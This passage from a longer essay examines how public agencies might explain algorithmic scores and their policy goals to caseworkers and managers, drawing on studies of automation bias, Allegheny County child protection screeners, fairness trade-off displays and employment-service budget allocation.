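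Schoeffer and colleagues found this kind of shift in an experiment. When the highlights were gendered, participants moved decisions against the stereotype, and error rates for women and men became more equal. When the highlights were job-related, participants relied on the system in ways that reinforced the stereotype, and the gap in error rates grew. The recommendations were equally biased in both groups. An agency could therefore make its staff less alert to bias by removing the obviously gendered inputs, even if the model's recommendations stayed the same.

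If most of the carers in an employment service's records are women, care duties act as a proxy, an input that carries information about gender without naming it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that explanations didn't change how fair people thought a model was when its bias came through a proxy. An adviser who sees "care duties −0.08" may likewise read it as a fact about availability for work rather than about gender.

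The same paper found that explanations on their own made decisions less equal between women and men, even when participants recognised the model as unfair. By contrast, Schoeffer and colleagues saw an improvement with gendered highlights, so whether explanations make decisions more or less equal seems to depend on the task and on how researchers present the explanation. An agency could not have relied on people in either experiment to correct a bias just because they had noticed it.

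### Whether trained staff behave differently

Automation bias means following a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person being judged. An operator could show either one without the other. Online volunteers may follow bad advice more readily than people who make such decisions for a living.

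Three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, tested for automation bias and for a tendency to follow predictions that match stereotypes. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. The researchers found no automation bias in any of the three experiments. In the second, members of the public were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

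The civil servants didn't show this selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they didn't compare officials who knew about the scandal with those who didn't. The effect might also fade as people forget the scandal.

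*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy were less susceptible to automation bias than the general public. It describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and argues that training in decision-making and in AI can lower the risk. But people who go to a military academy differ from the public in many ways besides their training. The paper also warns that reducing automation bias doesn't necessarily reduce algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is good. A course that teaches advisers to be suspicious of scores could therefore reduce automation bias but leave algorithm aversion unchanged, or make it worse.

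These experiments give reason to doubt that civil servants would accept wrong recommendations as readily as Bansal's participants did. But because they tested advice rather than explanations, they don't show whether an explanation would make officials more or less likely to spot the wrong ones. Child protection workers in Allegheny caught miscalculated scores with no explanation on the screen by comparing each score with what they knew about the family. To find out what explanations add, an agency could show them to half its staff, give the other half only the score, and include some test cases with known errors.

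### What child protection workers asked for

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, asked 12 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County about ten possible changes to its screening tool. For seven of these, they asked whether the change would be helpful, and the table gives the workers' responses. Not every worker had time to discuss every change.

| Idea | Workers' response |
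|---|---|
| Add or remove facts and people, and see how the score changes | Helpful to 8 of 8 |
| List factors the tool did and didn't consider | Helpful to 6 of 8 |
| Point out factors the worker may have missed, when she disagrees with the score | At least somewhat helpful to 6 of 7 |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | At least somewhat useful to 6 of 9 |
| Give workers feedback on their own past decisions | At least somewhat helpful to 4 of 6 |
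| Flag what makes a case unusual | More welcome than the uncertainty curve |
| Draw a curve around the score to show uncertainty | Most found the sketch unhelpful |

The most popular idea was to give workers control over the model's inputs. The researchers offered this partly as a way to learn how the model works, but workers also wanted it to correct the score. One supervisor described a father who went to jail ten years ago and has since become "a productive citizen". An attribution might show her that his record raised the score, but control over the inputs would also let her see what the score would be without it.

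Such control looks much like the hidden editing of assessments in Wisconsin, but the Allegheny workers suggested safeguards. Two screeners wanted supervisors to see both the original score and the changed one, and a supervisor proposed that workers explain each change in writing. The record would then show the disagreement. Nobody has built this version of the tool, and Kawakami and colleagues point out that building and validating it would take considerable technical work.

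Workers liked the list of factors as a way to justify disagreeing with a score, but they wanted the details behind each factor. One screener objected to the example "This is the mother's fourth referral" because all four reports could be about the same harmless incident, and she would have to read them to judge what the factor means.

Some workers thought that seeing the outcomes of similar past cases would make decisions more consistent, while others feared it would entrench old biases. One supervisor rejected the comparison altogether: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." That objection also applies to the score, since a statistical model predicts what will happen to one family from what happened to others. It applies less to a caseworker who consults earlier files, because she can read why a colleague made a decision and judge whether the reason fits her client.

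Workers had little use for a curve that showed how far the true score might lie from the displayed one. Some said they would just look at the peak. They found it easier to act on a specific reason for doubt, such as missing data. One screener recalled a child with serious behavioural health problems who got a low score but whose case the agency investigated anyway. The tool had no record of the child's treatment because it had been in another county. A note that records might be missing would have pointed to the problem.

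These are opinions about proposals that the study didn't test on real cases. Workers may like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, as Bansal's participants did. The interviews are better evidence of what workers want to know when they disagree with a score. Usually they wanted to know something about the family.

### Disagreements over facts and over aims

None of these ideas would have resolved one disagreement. All five workers whom Kawakami and colleagues asked agreed that the risk the tool predicts, removal from home, is different from the one they assess. Even a perfect explanation of the score would explain only the predicted risk of removal. The researchers warn that better interfaces may achieve little until the county deals with this mismatch.

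An output explanation can settle a disagreement over facts. If a score is high because the tool counted a father who has no contact with the child, the worker and her manager can check that and agree on what to do. Staff can also check whether a jobseeker still has care duties, or whether the model's data included a job offer.

Explaining a score helps with a disagreement over aims only indirectly, by showing people that they disagree. A supervisor in Allegheny wanted to know how much weight the tool gives to receiving public assistance, compared with earning more than $100,000. If she learned that public assistance raises the score, she might object that the county was treating poverty as a danger to children, while a colleague might consider it a sensible predictor. *Explaining Models* (2019) found a similar split in an experiment. Explanations that show how a result depends on a particular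 feature were the most effective kind at exposing that feature's unfair impact, but only to people who already thought it unfair to use the feature.

The warehouse worker's caseworker could still make good use of an attribution by writing that the model took off 0.08 for care duties, but that the classes take place while his daughter is at school. Her manager can check the timetable and, if the classes fit, may approve the course without discussing what the service is for. But he might agree that they fit and still refuse because he wants places to go to the people who will find work fastest. The caseworker then needs to know whether that is really the service's policy, which she can't learn from a breakdown of the 0.37 score.

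## Explaining the agency's goals and the combined effect of decisions

A manager who wants quick results and so refuses the warehouse worker a course may be applying the service's policy or a personal preference. The caseworker needs a goal explanation to find out which, because it describes what the agency wants the policy to achieve and how operators' combined decisions affect that goal.

Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest several ways to provide this information, some for operators and some for managers. The table lists them along with a related idea, a display of how well each option serves each aim.

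| Explanation | Who gets it | What it contains | Conflict it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked statement of aims | Operators | Which aims matter most, and by how much | A client's need conflicts with a general aim |
| Example cases | Operators | Cases in which managers would expect an override | The recommendation ignores something important about the client |
| Running statistics | Operators | What all operators have decided so far | Each office is fair but the total isn't |
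| Forecasts | Operators and managers | Expected changes in society | A decision helps now but may do harm later |
| Trade-off display | Mainly managers | What each option would achieve on each aim | Two of the agency's own aims compete |
| Report on overrides | Managers | The values that operators' decisions seem to reflect | Operators and managers want different things |

Tschiatschek and colleagues did not test any of their suggestions with operators, so the support for these suggestions comes from argument and from studies of people in other roles.

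### Stating the aims

Agencies usually describe their aims too broadly to decide an individual case. *Better Together? The Role of Explanations in Supporting Novices* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports that Austria's employment service wanted its algorithm to make consultations more efficient, make support more effective and reduce arbitrary decisions. An adviser who knew these aims still couldn't tell whether the 54-year-old bookbinder should get an expensive course.

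Ranking the aims is of limited help, because under a strict ranking the second aim only breaks ties. Suppose the service puts getting people into work first and fair access for carers second. A course would raise the warehouse worker's chance of finding work by 15 percentage points, so he would lose his place to anyone who would gain 16, even though he is a carer. If managers don't want that, they have to say how much employment they would give up for fair access. They could tell caseworkers to prefer a carer unless another applicant would gain at least 6 points more. The warehouse worker would then get a place ahead of someone who would gain 20 points, but not ahead of someone who would gain 25.

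Managers may find it hard to defend the figure of 6, or to agree on any figure. If De Graaf is right that some values can't be measured on a common scale, more careful drafting won't produce the correct number.

Example cases partly avoid the problem, because people who can't agree on a number may still agree about the warehouse worker. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest adding examples to the explanation of a score to show when managers would expect an operator to depart from the score. The service could describe a carer whose classes took place during school hours, so the caseworker rightly approved the course against the software's advice. It could also describe a carer whose classes clashed with his duties, where managers would expect the caseworker to accept the recommendation. Once managers have published the first example, they can't easily treat a similar override as disobedience.

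Two examples won't cover every case, however. If a client's classes clash with his care duties on one afternoon a week, his caseworker still has to judge which example his case resembles more. She could ask her manager, and the manager's answer could become a third example.

### Showing what one aim costs another

Managers need to know what they would give up for an aim before they can say how much it is worth. Suppose, for example, that the two hypothetical offices share 80 courses. Office A has 80 women and 20 men as clients, office B has 20 women and 80 men, and each office treats women and men alike. Office B is in a town with more vacancies, so a course there gets an extra person into work 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in office A.

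| Courses in office A | Courses in office B | Extra people in work | Women given a course | Men given a course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 22 | 28% | 52% |
| 30 | 50 | 21 | 34% | 46% |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 46% | 34% |

If managers care only about employment and equal access, they can rule out the last option, because an even split does better on both. The other three options are Pareto-optimal, which means managers can't improve on one aim without doing worse on the other. Managers still have to decide whether closing a gap of 24 percentage points with the even split is worth having two fewer people find work.

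Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, built a display of this kind for models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, using US court data published by the news organisation ProPublica. Users could adjust a control to make the model predict reoffending more often, which meant it missed fewer people who would reoffend but wrongly flagged more who would not. They could also choose a point on a curve that plotted total errors against disparity. To measure disparity, the researchers compared two groups on the number of people wrongly predicted to reoffend and the number wrongly predicted not to, and used the larger difference.

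In one set of models, reducing the disparity between Black and white defendants from 158 people to 21 increased total errors from 1,253 to 1,651. The dataset had 3,000 defendants, so the most equal model was wrong more than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A manager who saw only the curve could miss that, so a display should also include a simple benchmark, such as the error rate expected from random guessing.

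The researchers tested the display on members of the US public and analysed 286 people's answers. Participants without it answered 37 per cent of the questions about trade-offs correctly, compared with 56 per cent for those who saw defendants as coloured dots and 66 per cent for those who read the same information as text. The difference between the two formats could be due to chance. These results rest on only two questions, and people who used the display didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher.

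Understanding the trade-off didn't lead participants to the same choice. About 22 per cent picked a model with the least disparity, and 17 per cent picked one with the fewest errors. Yu and colleagues also interviewed six criminal-justice experts. One said the display could make a trade-off clear but "cannot help with the normative questions".

If an agency gave every operator such a display and let them choose their own balance, similar clients would therefore probably get different decisions. The agency would do better to use the display when it sets the policy. Operators could then see which option managers chose and what they gave up for it. A caseworker who knew that managers had accepted two fewer people in work for the sake of equal access would have some idea of how much they valued that access.

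### Figures that caseworkers can't change

Tschiatschek and colleagues want operators to see running statistics on everyone's decisions, with suggestions for how to take the statistics into account. Under the original budgets, caseworkers in office A have no reason to suspect a problem until they see the regional gap between 28 and 52 per cent.

The operators in office A can't close the regional gap between women and men while treating both alike, because their office has most of the women and few of the courses. Even if they reserved all 20 of their courses for women and gave none to men, the regional figures would still be 32 per cent for women and 48 per cent for men. A manager can close the gap by moving 20 courses from office B to office A.

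From the regional total alone, the manager might conclude that caseworkers favour men and send the caseworkers on a course about bias. Figures for each office would show him that the caseworkers are treating men and women equally and that the budgets cause the gap.

Caseworkers can also tell him things he would need to know before moving the money, such as whether enough people in office A want a course and whether the local college has room for another 20 students. A monthly note that 12 suitable applicants left without a place would be more useful to him than a log of overrides, which wouldn't include those applicants if the software had never recommended them.

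*Rethinking the Loop* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, deals with human oversight in US public benefits. According to Digital Government Hub, the report recommends structured feedback mechanisms, among other practices. In an employment service, this could be as simple as a form for reporting shortages and a manager who has to reply.

Running statistics can also turn into quotas. Suppose managers tell staff that 40 per cent of women who want a course should get one, and at present 28 out of 100 do. If caseworkers persuade 30 of the others not to apply, the rate rises to 28 out of 70, or 40 per cent, but no more women get a course. A caseworker might also give the last place of the month to a woman it would hardly help, to meet the quota.

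Some child protection workers in Allegheny County felt pressure to agree with the score. This suggests that people will adjust their decisions to a figure their managers watch, although it is only indirect evidence of how they would respond to group statistics. The service could reduce this risk by publishing the number of applicants and courses along with the rate, and by holding managers, rather than individual caseworkers, responsible for the regional gap.

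### Forecasts of long-term effects

Decisions that serve an agency's aims today may work against them later. For example, if an agency gives few training courses to older people, employers meet fewer retrained older applicants and may become less willing to hire them. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest forecasting employment in each age group under different assumptions about how operators behave, so that managers can consider these effects when choosing an algorithm.

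A service may be more confident about the difference between two forecasts than about either forecast alone. Suppose it expects 58 to 66 per cent of people over 50 to be in work in five years if advisers follow the software, and 60 to 70 per cent if advisers move one older client in ten to a group with more support. These ranges overlap considerably, but much of the uncertainty is about events such as a recession, which would lower both figures. The service could report that the extra support would probably add between 1 and 5 percentage points.

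Even a good forecast of that difference wouldn't help an adviser much in deciding about the bookbinder. The forecast is for a policy of moving one in ten older clients, and it doesn't identify which ones. The adviser is also one of hundreds, so her decision hardly affects the overall result. Managers can use the forecast to decide how many places to fund for older clients, and advisers can then decide who would benefit most.

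A forecast also requires agreement about what to count. Tschiatschek and colleagues acknowledge that public services often can't tell for years whether their help has worked, and that people dispute the measures of success. If a service forecasts only the number of people in work, an adviser won't learn whether the service's policy leads to lasting jobs.

### What managers can learn from overrides

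Managers may also want to know which values their operators are acting on. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest inferring an operator's values from her decisions, comparing those values with the intended ones, and using the comparison to instruct particular operators.

Suppose a caseworker gives a place to a carer who would gain 15 points over someone who would gain 20. This implies she thinks fair access is worth at least 5 points. In another case she turns down a carer who would gain 8 points in favour of someone who would gain 20, so she seems to value fair access at no more than 12. If managers had valued it at 6, they couldn't tell from these two decisions whether she agreed.

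The inference also assumes that she believed the estimates. If she thought the first carer would gain 22 points because local firms wanted part-time bookkeepers, she might have put no weight on fair access. The housing-data experiment suggested that a few overrides would rarely reveal an operator's values anyway. Tschiatschek and colleagues' other suggestion is more promising. If operators change many recommendations, managers could interview them as well as analysing their decisions. In an interview, the caseworker could explain what she knew about local employers.

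Operators may see feedback on their past decisions as surveillance. When Kawakami and colleagues asked workers in Allegheny County about such feedback, a call screener and a supervisor feared that managers would use it to watch workers more closely and judge them negatively. But another screener was keen to compare her recommendations with her supervisors' final decisions, and expected colleagues to turn the feedback into a friendly competition. A second supervisor said that most feedback was negative and hoped a new system would also tell workers what they had done well.

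Workers also questioned which outcomes should count. The supervisor who wanted more positive feedback suggested counting only what happened within 90 days of a decision. A child might enter care much later because a single mother had died, which nobody handling the original call could have predicted. A 90-day limit would make feedback fairer to workers, but it would leave out the slow deterioration that the county's two-year score was designed to predict.

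A service could give each operator confidential feedback on her own decisions and give managers only office-wide figures. But that would also protect an operator who overrides recommendations out of prejudice. Managers need a way to examine an operator's cases, perhaps after a complaint or when her decisions differ from her colleagues' by more than chance would explain. They should then read her reasons before drawing conclusions about her values.

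### Evidence from people in other roles

Three studies by Timothée Schmude and colleagues examined what people want to know about public algorithms besides how the algorithms calculate a score. None of the participants was using an algorithm to decide cases.

In the study of novices, Schmude and colleagues gave 43 people without technical expertise, alone or in groups, up to 36 short explanations of the Austrian employment algorithm. The explanations covered the data, the system's workings, its use and its context, including why the employment service wanted it and who was responsible. Participants answered questions about a fictional jobseeker and then decided whether the service should use the system. Some were job counsellors or trainers, but they too judged the system, not a real client.

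Context was the only category of explanation that participants requested in every session. This suggests that people want to know what an agency is trying to achieve, at least when they have to judge its plans.

Explanations didn't persuade everyone to accept the service's view. Of the 43 participants, seven turned against the system and six came to support it. One participant stopped supporting it after seeing how the model weighted gender and care duties, and concluded, "As much as I like the idea, I don't like the parameters." Some participants in another group switched to supporting the system mainly to reach agreement, so the explanations weren't the only influence. An agency that explains its goals should be prepared for some staff to object to them.

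The second study, *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), draws on interviews with 14 experts in AI regulation to distinguish descriptive explainability (how a system works) from normative explainability (the norms and reasons behind its decisions and its use). Goal explanations are mostly normative. A breakdown of the warehouse worker's score describes how his care duties lowered it, while a goal explanation would have to justify counting those duties against him.

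The experts also discussed a French system that predicts welfare fraud. Several thought that explanations would achieve little for the people it affected until someone dealt with problems in the policy itself. One noted that an agency may have to apply values that politicians chose for it. These are opinions, but they point to a limit on goal explanations. If a service told the caseworker that it gave no weight to access for carers, she would understand its policy but could still think it unjust.

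In the third study, *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and challenging the decisions of a welfare fraud detection system. The counsellors gave priority to information about procedure and to tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how clients might feel.

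Caseworkers may have similar priorities. The warehouse worker's caseworker might want to know who can approve an exception, and how long approval takes, before she reads a five-year forecast. But she may need to know more about the agency's aims than counsellors do, because they help people contest decisions, whereas she has to make them and divide a limited number of places.

### Population goals in a single case

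Some people would object to showing a caseworker population goals at all. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns argues that human judgement serves individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from others. A predictive model can't do this, because it relies on what happened to other people with similar records. More data about the warehouse worker would make the match closer, but the prediction would still be based on other people's outcomes. If the caseworker is there to consider what is particular about him, a screen showing her that carers are behind this month could distract her from her job.

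This argument is strongest when an official decides whether to punish someone or intrude on a family. A judge can't justify jailing a young man by saying that the state has already kept enough people out of custody this year. A supervisor also shouldn't investigate a family to even out the investigation rates of two groups. The argument is also strong when the law entitles everyone who meets certain conditions to a benefit, because the number of other people receiving it doesn't affect whether a particular person qualifies.

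It is weaker when an office has 20 courses and 60 people who could benefit. However carefully the caseworker studies the warehouse worker's situation, she can't tell from that alone whether he should get a place before somebody else. She needs a standard for comparing him with the other applicants. If each caseworker made up her own, similar clients would get different treatment. A legislature or an agency can properly set that standard, and may consider the whole population when it does.

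The caseworker should still be able to connect the goal to the individual applicant. If the service aims to help people whose care duties keep them out of work, the warehouse worker's care for his daughter is a reason to help him. She can explain that reason to him and to an applicant she turns down. If she chooses him only because the office is one carer short of its monthly target, any other carer would have done just as well. The applicant she turned down could then fairly complain that she hadn't compared the two applicants' needs.

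When the manager moves 20 courses from office B to office A, some people in office B will miss out, and he owes them a reason for dividing the budget that way. He can give a reason that concerns the whole region, because he isn't choosing between two applicants. The caseworkers in both offices can then decide who gets the courses by considering each applicant.
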